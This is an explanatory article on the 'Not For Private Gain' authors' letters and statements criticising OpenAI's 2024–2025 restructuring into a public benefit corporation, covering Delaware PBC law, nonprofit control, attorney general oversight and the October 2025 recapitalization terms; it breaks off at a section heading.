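# The "Not For Private Gain" authors' follow-up critiques of OpenAI's restructuring, 2025–2026

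## OpenAI's original structure and the April 2025 letter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and from 2019 it raised money through a for-profit subsidiary that the charity controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and advocacy groups published *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Several of the letter's lead authors, with some new colleagues, followed it with a second letter in May 2025, a statement on the completed restructuring in November 2025, and a report in September 2026 on OpenAI's compliance with the terms the two states had set.

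OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) is a charity whose purpose, or mission, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Not for Private Gain (2025) stressed that the mission is not to build AGI. Under the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles for carrying out the mission, OpenAI also fulfills the mission if its work helps others achieve the same outcome. The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to AGI first (the stop-and-assist commitment).

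### The structure from 2019 to 2025

In its early years the nonprofit relied on donations, which OpenAI (2024) puts at about $137 million in cash, plus computing credits. By 2019 its leaders thought building AGI would cost roughly $10 billion. Donors would not give that much, and a charity has no shares to sell. So OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money. The subsidiary later became a limited liability company (the LLC).

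The board governed the nonprofit, which wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, a small entity with the power to manage the LLC. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, a holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors and owned most of the LLC, while Microsoft held a minority economic interest. The nonprofit had full control despite its small equity stake, which was around 2% in the 2023 press reporting that Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) relied on. In Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, the UCLA law professor Jill Horwitz called the arrangement "very carefully structured" to produce that result.

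The LLC's operating agreement, the contract that sets the company's rules, established what its controllers had to aim for. In the May follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain (2025) quoted the central clause, which gives the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." The full agreement is not public, but the same clause opens the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a holding company in the OpenAI group. There it is followed by a warning to members that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to make one.

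Profit caps limited how much each investor could receive, and everything above the caps went to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment. OpenAI negotiated the caps with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds. It has not disclosed the details of the later caps, which makes the nonprofit's claim on the excess very hard to value.

Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, which the nonprofit would govern. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described most of these arrangements to Congress in May 2023 and testified that the structure ensured OpenAI "remains focused on" its long-term mission.

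Six months later, in November 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Altman, and employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft. Within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, treats the episode as a sign that OpenAI had already drifted from its commitments. It argues that this happened because OpenAI had shielded its board from shareholders but not from employees with equity or from a supplier as powerful as Microsoft. The episode is a problem for any defense of the 2019 structure, because the board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not keep him from returning.

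### How a public benefit corporation differs

OpenAI wanted to turn the LLC into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Under section 365 of Delaware's PBC law, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. By default, the law doesn't rank these, whereas the LLC's operating agreement put the mission first.

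Enforcement differs even more. A PBC's directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. Under section 367, shareholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. OpenAI was not listed, and at its reported value of $300 billion in April 2025, a 2% holding would have been worth about $6 billion.

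Even a shareholder that large would struggle in court. Directors meet their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." This standard protects them equally against investors who want more profit and investors who want more public benefit. The signers of the April letter warned that only shareholders, who have every reason to favor returns, could sue to change how directors balance the two. They were right about who may sue but probably overstated how much the suits would achieve, and *Amoral Drift* notes that there has been very little public litigation of this kind. The corporate form leaves directors a great deal of freedom, and whether they use it for the mission depends on who appoints them and what else binds them.

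OpenAI had once given its own reasons for avoiding the form. In 2019 someone on the forum Hacker News asked Greg Brockman, now its president, why the company had not become a PBC. Brockman answered that it needed custom rules, and gave as examples a fiduciary duty to the Charter, capped returns and full control by the nonprofit. (A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for a given purpose or set of people.)

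### Why two attorneys general had a say

A charity has no shareholders to hold its directors accountable. Typically, only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of the directors' duties. For OpenAI, the relevant attorneys general were those of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it holds its charitable assets.

In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." The April letter relied on the precedent of *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision under which the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. California law gives its attorney general the primary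 responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and ensuring that they follow their articles of incorporation.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California have drastic formal remedies. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen pointed out that Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that misuses its powers. In a letter to California's attorney general, it noted that the office can sue to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. OpenAI's deadline gave both officials more usable leverage. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that OpenAI needed both states' approval and had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

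Much of the later argument depends on a limit to what the attorneys general can oversee. They supervise charities, not ordinary companies, so they could oversee OpenAI's commercial decisions only because the nonprofit's board controlled the LLC and answered to them for how it used that control. If the nonprofit lost control, the attorneys general would lose most of their power over those decisions.

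Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after news of OpenAI's planned conversion. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office asked OpenAI for information late that year but would not confirm that it was investigating.

### The December 2024 proposal

OpenAI set out its plan in a post on 27 December 2024. The LLC would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and the OpenAI mission as its stated public benefit. The authors' November 2025 statement says OpenAI had not committed to making the mission the PBC's public benefit, but the December post explicitly includes this. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business." The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the LLC for PBC shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire its own staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education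 and science.

OpenAI's first argument for restructuring was that it once again needed more money than it had imagined, as large companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. It wrote that investors were willing to invest, but at this scale they wanted conventional equity and "less structural bespokeness." In an April 2025 court filing, it said that investors in its latest rounds had insisted on terms that would release them from some commitments, or let them take their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. It also argued that ordinary equity, which its main competitors could all offer, would help it hire.

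OpenAI also argued that restructuring would benefit the charity. It promised "one of the best resourced non-profits in history," with shares worth many times what donors had given. It complained that the existing structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do more than control the for-profit, and kept the board from directly considering the interests of those financing the mission.

The post did not mention the profit caps. Fortune (2024) judged that a more traditional structure would likely change both the limits on investor returns and the exception for AGI.

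### The April 2025 letter

The letter to Bonta and Jennings is dated 17 April 2025, and the group published it on 23 April. More than 30 people and organizations signed. Page Hedley, a lawyer who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018, is listed first, and nine other former employees also signed. Tyler Whitmer signed for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and Nathan Calvin and Sunny Gandhi for the advocacy group Encode AI. The academics included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Michael Dorff, and the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Hinton, Stiglitz and Hart are Nobel laureates. Hart and Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure wears down a company's social commitments.

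The signers named six safeguards in the existing structure and judged what would become of each under the December plan:

| | Safeguard | Under the December 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Profit motives rank below the charitable purpose | No |
| 2 | Leaders have a fiduciary duty to advance the charitable purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | No |
| 3 | Caps limit investors' profits, and the nonprofit owns everything above them | Rumored no |
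| 4 | OpenAI commits to a board with an independent majority | Unknown |
| 5 | AGI, once developed, belongs to the nonprofit for the benefit of humanity | No by default |
| 6 | OpenAI keeps the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment | Unknown |

The first two conclusions follow from public benefit corporation law and the loss of nonprofit control. OpenAI had published so little that the rest were guesses, some better supported than others. The signers based their guess about the profit caps on press reports that recent investments depended on removing them.

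"Not For Private Gain" asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring, keep the nonprofit in control, and provide answers to 13 questions. These included what had changed between Altman's 2023 testimony and the 2024 restructuring plans, and who would own AGI. The letter also called for a board with its own staff and budget, prompt information from management, and a majority of directors with no financial interest in the for-profit. It wanted any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring to be removed.

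The signers thought fair market value, which other critics wanted the nonprofit to receive, was the wrong test. Under California case law, a charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, and the signers doubted that any sum could buy back as much influence over AGI as the nonprofit already had. They compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work. They also noted that the shares on offer would only replace the economic interest the nonprofit already held, so the plan, as OpenAI had described it, included no compensation for giving up control.

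The signers also rejected OpenAI's appeal to competition. They wrote that OpenAI's structure carries competitive disadvantages by design, and that winning the race serves the mission only if humanity is better off with OpenAI in front. They cited press reports that OpenAI had cut back safety testing and had failed to give a safety team the computing power it had promised. One objection is that all of this happened under nonprofit control, so the safeguards cannot have been worth much. The signers replied in a footnote that when OpenAI strains against a commitment, the remedy is to enforce it. That is legally sound, but it relies on two state offices that had not yet publicly enforced anything against OpenAI.

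According to OpenAI's own filing, investors objected to its unfamiliar capital structure, particularly the profit caps. "Not For Private Gain" argued that OpenAI had not explained why simplifying the caps required removing the nonprofit from control.

In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the nonprofit "will be strengthened" and that any changes would be made so that the broader public could benefit from AI. The spokesperson said the for-profit would be a PBC like Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work," and Elon Musk's xAI, but that, unlike them, it would support a nonprofit. The group answered that none of the former OpenAI employees who had signed worked at Anthropic. The spokesperson also pointed to a new commission that would advise on the nonprofit's philanthropy. OpenAI was describing a richer charity, which the signers had not disputed, but did not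 address who would control the technology. On 5 May, twelve days after the letter was published, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

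## The May 2025 plan, the first follow-up and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI published its revised plan in a short statement from Bret Taylor, who chairs the nonprofit's board, and a letter from Altman to employees. The nonprofit would keep control of the business and become a large shareholder. The LLC would still become a PBC, with the same mission as the nonprofit, and investors and employees would hold ordinary stock. OpenAI (2025) wrote that its board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and holding a "constructive dialogue" with the offices of both attorneys general. If that account is right, the two offices won the change in private talks rather than in court.

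The new plan openly dropped the profit caps. Altman wrote that they had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies." Later that month, on the Lawfare podcast *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025), Hedley responded to doubts that a cap of 100 times the investment limits anything. He said investors' unhappiness with the caps is a reason to think they do.

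According to O'Brien and Beaty (2025), in *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, Taylor would not tell reporters how large the nonprofit's stake would be. He said the nonprofit would choose the PBC's directors, who at first would probably be its own board members. In *OpenAI’s retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*, Oreskovic (2025) asked whether the nonprofit would have any real control over daily business, and whether new investors could dilute its votes. Microsoft was still negotiating over the arrangement.

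Investors seemed relaxed about the new plan. Altman said it might be easier to raise money as a "fully normal company," but that the plan was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed. SoftBank's finance chief told analysts that "nothing has really changed," as the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (2025). That remark could mean that SoftBank never minded nonprofit control, in which case OpenAI had no need to give it up in December, or that SoftBank expected the control to be weak.

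### The letter of 12 May

A week after the announcement, five authors wrote to Bonta and Jennings: Hedley, Whitmer, Calvin, Dorff and Vivian Dong, Whitmer's colleague at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They called the new plan possibly "a step in the right direction" (Not For Private Gain, 2025). Because OpenAI had published so few details, they assessed the plan under Delaware law's default rules and assumed no special terms beyond those OpenAI had publicly promised.

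They updated their table of six safeguards on that basis, but the ratings changed little. The priority of the charitable purpose over profit and the leaders' duty to advance that purpose, enforceable by the attorneys general, both went from "No" to "No by default." The profit caps went from "Rumored no" to "No." The nonprofit's ownership of AGI stayed at "No by default," and the independent board majority and the stop-and-assist commitment stayed at "Unknown."

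The rest of the letter is about the two safeguards that had improved slightly. The authors wrote that giving up the caps and the nonprofit's claim to AGI could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors. But they thought it mattered more whether anyone could still legally require OpenAI to put the mission first. They argued in three steps that nobody could.

1. **The directors' duty would change.** PBC directors would only have to balance the mission against other interests, unless the certificate of incorporation put it first, as the LLC's agreement did. Nonprofit control would not alter this, because a director whom the nonprofit elects owes the same duty as one whom investors elect.
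2. **The nonprofit would elect the managers but no longer manage.** It had the power to run the LLC itself, but in a corporation that power belongs to the directors. The authors cited *Weinstein Enterprises v. Orloff*, a 2005 case in which the Delaware Supreme Court described shareholders' control as "often latent and indirect in form." Shareholders elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and approve or reject fundamental transactions.
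3. **The attorneys general would lose whatever power the nonprofit lost.** Short of criminal activity, they could not act directly against a PBC board that preferred profit to purpose.

If the nonprofit's board thought a new model too dangerous to release, under the LLC it could order the company to hold the model back, and an attorney general could sue if the board neglected its duty to do so. Under the default PBC, the nonprofit could ask the company's directors to wait and replace them if they refused. Even the power to replace directors was uncertain on 12 May, since the authors were relying on a press report that OpenAI had not yet decided whether the nonprofit could fire directors or executives.

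A footnote explains why the authors thought the power to fire directors would not be enough. PBC directors might choose profit because they believe their duty to balance requires it in the circumstances. If the nonprofit fired them, their replacements would face the same circumstances and duty, and might have to make the same choice even if they expected to be fired too.

This example is weaker than it looks because it requires the law to compel directors to choose profit. Such situations should be rare, since Delaware protects almost any informed and disinterested balance between profit and mission. Replacement directors who cared about the mission could nearly always favor it safely, and directors who knew that the nonprofit could dismiss them would already have a reason to do so. A month later, in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (2025), Dorff and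 Whitmer argued more narrowly and more convincingly that Delaware law permits PBC directors, including those picked by a nonprofit, to choose profit over purpose. The LLC's agreement had not left that choice to the directors.

### Was the mission "toothless"?

The authors called a PBC's obligation to its public benefit "toothless in practice." Only significant shareholders can enforce it, and the authors knew of no reported case in which any had, more than a decade after Delaware passed the law. On the podcast, Hedley asked how often shareholders would sue a company for favoring them too much.

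Ordinary investors would almost never sue the PBC's directors, but the nonprofit could. Its stake would be large enough to meet the legal threshold for a suit, and it would have its own duty to advance the mission. If it had good grounds to sue and did nothing, an attorney general could, in principle, hold its board responsible. "Toothless" therefore goes too far as a description of the law.

It is more convincing as a prediction. The nonprofit would probably lose such a suit unless the decision was extreme or the directors had a conflict of interest. Firing directors would also be faster than suing them, so the right to sue adds little to the nonprofit's power to fire them. The overlap between the boards weakens both powers, because the nonprofit's directors would have to fire or sue themselves. Taylor had expected this overlap, and in November Not for Private Gain counted only one nonprofit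 director who did not also sit on the PBC's board.

Gad Weiss, a fellow in law and business at New York University, said on the podcast that investors and Altman will hold some control over OpenAI however its documents allocate board seats, because the company depends on both. This counts against both OpenAI's assurances and the authors' remedies, which relied on formal powers. In 2023, the board's formal power to fire Altman was not enough to keep him out. Weiss also suggested that society could gain if a more conventional structure made OpenAI a stronger competitor.

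### What the authors asked for

The authors proposed one change they considered essential and two alternative ways of enforcing it. They did not ask the attorneys general to block the revised plan.

The essential change was to write into the PBC's certificate of incorporation that officers and directors owe their primary fiduciary duty to the mission and the Charter, with all other interests subordinate, including those of shareholders. The wording should favor the mission at least as strongly as the LLC's agreement did. The authors pointed out that Delaware lets a certificate define and limit the powers of directors and stockholders, provided that the terms do not conflict with state law. That proviso is important, because the PBC statute itself requires balancing. (In October the attorneys general obtained a mission-first rule of this kind, but only for safety and security decisions.)

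OpenAI could make the duty enforceable through a contract that gave the nonprofit at least the powers it had held under the LLC's agreement. The most basic was the power to fire the PBC's directors and executives. OpenAI would have to protect all these powers from later amendment or dilution. The authors also repeated their April requests for a board with enough independence, information and resources to use them.

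Otherwise, OpenAI could write an enforcement regime into the certificate, with oversight at least as independent and robust as the attorneys general provided at the time. The letter does not describe such a regime. In June, Dorff and Whitmer suggested an independent commission of AI experts as one possibility.

The proposal left room for a deal. It let OpenAI have its simpler capital structure, and its central request did not depend on restoring the caps or the nonprofit's claim to AGI, the two protections most directly at odds with investors' financial interests. The authors also wrote that the reversal had shown the nonprofit's board to be "open minded and responsive to external concerns."

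### OpenAI's answer

In OpenAI's brief direct response to the authors, a spokesperson told Reuters that the nonprofit would continue to control the PBC, "full stop," and that any suggestion otherwise was inaccurate, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s for-profit plan switch isn’t enough, opponents say* (2025).

OpenAI's lawyers, Ann O'Leary and William Savitt, gave a fuller defense in a 13-page letter to Bonta on 15 May. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) replied to a separate coalition of California nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that had petitioned Bonta on 9 April. But it dealt with many of the same issues and settled one question the authors had raised three days earlier. The nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint PBC directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason." It would also have consent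 rights over major decisions, including changes to the mission and any sale of the company.

The lawyers effectively agreed with the authors that the law requires PBC directors to balance the mission against other interests. They presented this as an advantage, because it would make the company accountable to investors while the nonprofit kept it faithful to the mission. Yet a few pages earlier they had reassured Bonta that Microsoft had invested in the LLC with profit "always subordinated to the social mission," and they did not promise that profit would remain subordinate in the PBC.

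In one passage, the lawyers also described the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity," although under the Charter OpenAI can fulfill the mission without building AGI itself. They used the usual wording elsewhere in the letter.

Their legal defense made three main points:

- **OpenAI had not diverted charitable assets.** The nonprofit's assets were mainly its equity interests in the for-profit. It had received these in 2019 in exchange for other assets, at a fair value based on an independent valuation, and still held them for charitable purposes.
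- **Private gains for investors and employees did not breach the nonprofit's tax exemption.** A charity may pursue its mission through a company it controls, and the lawyers gave the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary develops the Firefox browser, as an example.
- **The coalition wanted remedies for something OpenAI was not doing.** The nonprofit was neither converting into a business nor selling control, so there was no transaction to block and no reason to put a price on control.

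OpenAI and the authors disagreed mainly over the claim about assets. If the nonprofit's assets are its shares, exchanging them for other shares of equal value protects the charity. The authors' April objection to fair market value still applied, because no valuation of the shares would show whether the nonprofit had lost some of its power over AGI. The lawyers promised that the nonprofit would "enjoy access to" the PBC's technology. Lovely took this to suggest that the nonprofit would have something like a license and would not own or control what OpenAI built.

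The lawyers wrote that many investors had declined to join recent funding rounds. Lovely took this as an admission that OpenAI's unusual governance had put investors off, and contrasted it with a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both can be true, since a round can attract more money than it needs while some investors stay away. The lawyers also blamed the lack of "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests" rather than oversight by the nonprofit. If that was the obstacle, OpenAI could remove it by issuing ordinary stock, without giving the mission lower priority.

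The lawyers were harsher about OpenAI's critics. They told Bonta that powerful detractors, "including Elon Musk," had sponsored a false narrative for commercial gain, and that the coalition's legal positions echoed those of competitors. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its rival xAI, was suing over the restructuring. Lovely counted Musk's name nearly twenty times in the letter. The lawyers also accused the coalition of wrongly claiming that OpenAI planned to eliminate nonprofit control, but the coalition had written on 9 April, almost a month before OpenAI dropped that plan.

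*Not For Private Gain* told Lovely that it was independent of the other groups, that none of its signatories worked for a competitor, and that it had taken no money from competitors, including Musk. Whitmer welcomed the power to hire and fire directors but called it "a far cry from the direct control" that the nonprofit had over the LLC.

Dorff and Whitmer developed this answer in Tech Policy Press on 11 June. They quoted OpenAI's list of the nonprofit's powers and called the consent rights necessary but far from sufficient. A veto over a sale or a new mission applies only to rare events, not to most decisions about developing and deploying AI. They warned that the attorneys general might end up supervising "a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment." They also made a request that was not in the May letter, asking that the certificate of incorporation spell out what it means for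 AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. The certificate is a public filing, so outsiders could then check OpenAI's conduct against it.

### The transparency letter and the subpoenas

On 4 August the authors addressed OpenAI directly in an open letter, published with The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, and EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California organizations. Encode (2025) reported more than 100 signers, including Hinton, Hart, nine former OpenAI staff members, and Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman. The signers accused OpenAI of "sitting on both sides of the table in a closed boardroom" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *Top AI Experts Concerned That OpenAI Has Betrayed Humankind*).

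The signers asked seven questions, including whether OpenAI would keep its legal duty to prioritize the mission, what role the nonprofit would have, and whether its directors stood to gain financially. They also asked about the profit caps, plans to commercialize AGI, the commitments in the Charter, and the LLC's operating agreement, which would have let outsiders compare the nonprofit's old powers with its new ones.

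The closest thing to an answer came on 11 September, when Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, promised that the PBC's governing documents would establish that "safety decisions must always be guided by this mission." He also put the nonprofit's planned stake at more than $100 billion. The promise partly answered the question about legal duty, but only for safety. Taylor did not mention the caps, the operating agreement or who would control AGI.

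Meanwhile, OpenAI had begun demanding documents from its critics. In August a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Calvin at his home, and OpenAI served Encode as well. Field identified at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025), including Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, where Whitmer and Dong work. OpenAI had therefore served both advocacy groups whose staff signed the May letter. It also served The Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston, who said OpenAI was in effect demanding a list of everyone the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

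OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its litigation with Musk. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had supported Musk in the case and had not fully disclosed its funding, according to Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025). OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. O'Leary likewise said the purpose was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Kwon added that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation and that having a sheriff deliver them is standard.

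Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments, which gave OpenAI a plausible reason to ask about its ties to him. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI models that Encode had helped promote. Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate critics. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great" and urged the company not to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one." Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying that Musk does not fund it. Calvin said that OpenAI had not responded as of 10 October.

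## The October 2025 recapitalization and the authors' mixed verdict

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI Group PBC (the PBC) replaced the LLC. Neither attorney general formally approved the deal, but each agreed not to object in return for commitments, of which the authors count 20.

The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) quotes Bonta describing a "robust investigation" over a year and a half, followed by "extensive negotiations." Jennings's office hired outside counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. The talks produced a memorandum of understanding in California and a statement of no objection in Delaware, with largely matching terms (together, the restructuring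 agreements).

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract between Bonta and the nonprofit. A San Francisco court hears any disputes, and neither side can end the contract alone. Bonta's promise not to object depends on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. Because the PBC is not a party, Bonta would probably have to enforce the PBC's promises through the nonprofit.

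### What OpenAI agreed to

The most important term requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security issues. The rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which Fried and Reiter (2026) quote at length in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*. The certificate adds that directors who follow the rule do not breach their duties and cannot be held liable for following it. For these decisions, this resolves the May letter's concern that PBC directors might feel legally bound to choose profit.

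Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the certificate does not define "safety and security decisions." The agreements specify only that the rule covers everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee does. The rule clearly covers holding back a dangerous model and normally does not cover setting the price of a ChatGPT subscription. It may or may not cover moving computing power from safety research to products, and the PBC's own board would usually decide first. Fried and Reiter, Harvard legal scholars who worry mainly about OpenAI's investors, expect the rule to apply broadly because so many AI projects raise safety issues.

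The Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract with the PBC must give the committee the right to approve safety and security actions, "consistent with current practice." The committee's powers come from a board document of 15 September 2024 that OpenAI had not published, so outsiders could not tell how extensive they were. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives the information its directors get.

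The nonprofit controls the PBC through special shares called Class N stock, which carry the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. Aguilar and Bracy note that the nonprofit could sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board, because the Class N stock is separate from its ordinary shares. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company, issue more Class N stock or weaken the rights attached to it. The nonprofit's board can choose to give up the Class N stock.

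Most of the other terms in the California agreement concern information and oversight:

- The PBC will publish the OpenAI Charter, whose principles it will use.
- A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, which excludes employees, managers and anyone with an interest that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's board decides who qualifies.
- Within a year, a second nonprofit director, in addition to Kolter, must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
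- The PBC must give the nonprofit the research, technology and staff support it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- The PBC must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- Members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter.
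- The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense.

The notice period gives the states time to react but no veto. An attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or sue.

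Both officials indicated they might. Bonta promised "a close eye on OpenAI," and Jennings told the *Financial Times* that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom," in remarks that Not For Private Gain quoted in its November statement.

OpenAI presented the result as a success for the mission. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) called it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" and wrote that OpenAI was better off for the changes it made after talking to the two offices. He argued that the PBC's success would now pay for the nonprofit's work, since the nonprofit's shares gain value as the PBC grows. The nonprofit committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience," technical work to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits.

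### The November 2025 statement

Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and Calvin published their assessment in November. They called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but also "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal. They compared eight components of the structure:

| Component | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
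| Nonprofit control | Yes, as manager | No | Approval of safety and security decisions; sole power to appoint PBC directors and shared power to remove them |
| Attorney general oversight | Yes | No | Yes, over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 commitments |
| Majority-independent board | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Nonprofit governance of AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Stop-and-assist commitment | Yes | No by default | Yes, with the rest of the Charter |
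| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | About 9–19%, based on press reports | 26%, plus a warrant |
| Philanthropy | Little | Health care, education and science | Health and AI resilience |

The December plan is a low baseline for judging the October terms. By the end of May 2025, OpenAI had already promised that the nonprofit would appoint and remove the PBC's directors and have a say over major transactions. Compared with those promises, the main gains in October were the mission-only rule, the Charter, the states' regular access to OpenAI and a guaranteed veto for the safety committee.

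The authors considered the committee's approval rights the most important change from the original proposal. They thought oversight by the attorneys general had narrowed, because the nonprofit controls less, but might increase in practice. The states can now enforce specific promises as well as general duties, and the meetings make contact routine if the states use them. The California agreement only requires OpenAI's people to be available.

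The authors' "Yes" for the stop-and-assist commitment is generous. They wrote that the commitment would legally bind the PBC only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it is not. The California text only requires the PBC to publish the Charter, although the Delaware Department of Justice describes the PBC as using the Charter's principles. The Charter may matter more as a standard for judging OpenAI, because it shows that the mission could require OpenAI to stop competing.

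The authors also questioned board independence. They thought some directors whom OpenAI calls independent had ties to it through other companies, and they disliked letting the PBC's board decide who counts as independent.

Outside safety and security, the usual balancing of profit and mission applies. The authors gave lobbying as an example of a decision where the two could conflict but the safety and security rule would not clearly apply. They called the nonprofit's loss of management control "a significant downgrade."

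Fried and Reiter disagree. They consider the new structure "very similar" to the old one because the same self-appointing directors control the business and investors could rarely stop them from putting the mission first. Their argument does not answer the authors' objection from May that PBC directors are just as free to put profit first.

The authors called the end of nonprofit governance of AGI "a poignant loss." Microsoft's license previously excluded AGI, which left open the possibility that OpenAI would never commercialize it. Microsoft now has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that reach AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods end when AGI is verified or in 2030, whichever comes first (Fortune, 2025). The authors accepted that nonprofit governance of AGI would have been hard to combine with OpenAI's plans to go public.

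They welcomed the larger philanthropic budget but saw conflicts of interest in it. For example, the nonprofit might avoid funding research that exposes risks in OpenAI's models, or favor job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT.

### How the outcome compares with the May requests

| Request in the May letter | Result |
|---|---|
| A certificate that puts the mission above all other interests | Partly met, for safety and security only |
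| Nonprofit powers at least as strong as under the LLC | Not met |
| Power to fire the PBC's directors | Met, although other shareholders have a limited power too |
| Power to fire the PBC's executives | Not met; the California agreement covers only directors |
| Protection of the nonprofit's powers from amendment and dilution | Largely met, through the Class N approval rights |
| A nonprofit board with enough information and resources | Partly met; it gets PBC information and support, but no guaranteed staff or budget of its own |
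| An independent nonprofit board | Mostly not met |

The certificate contains no independent enforcement regime, which the authors had proposed as an alternative to stronger nonprofit powers. The restructuring agreements partly serve the same purpose because two public officials can enforce them.

### Who can remove a director

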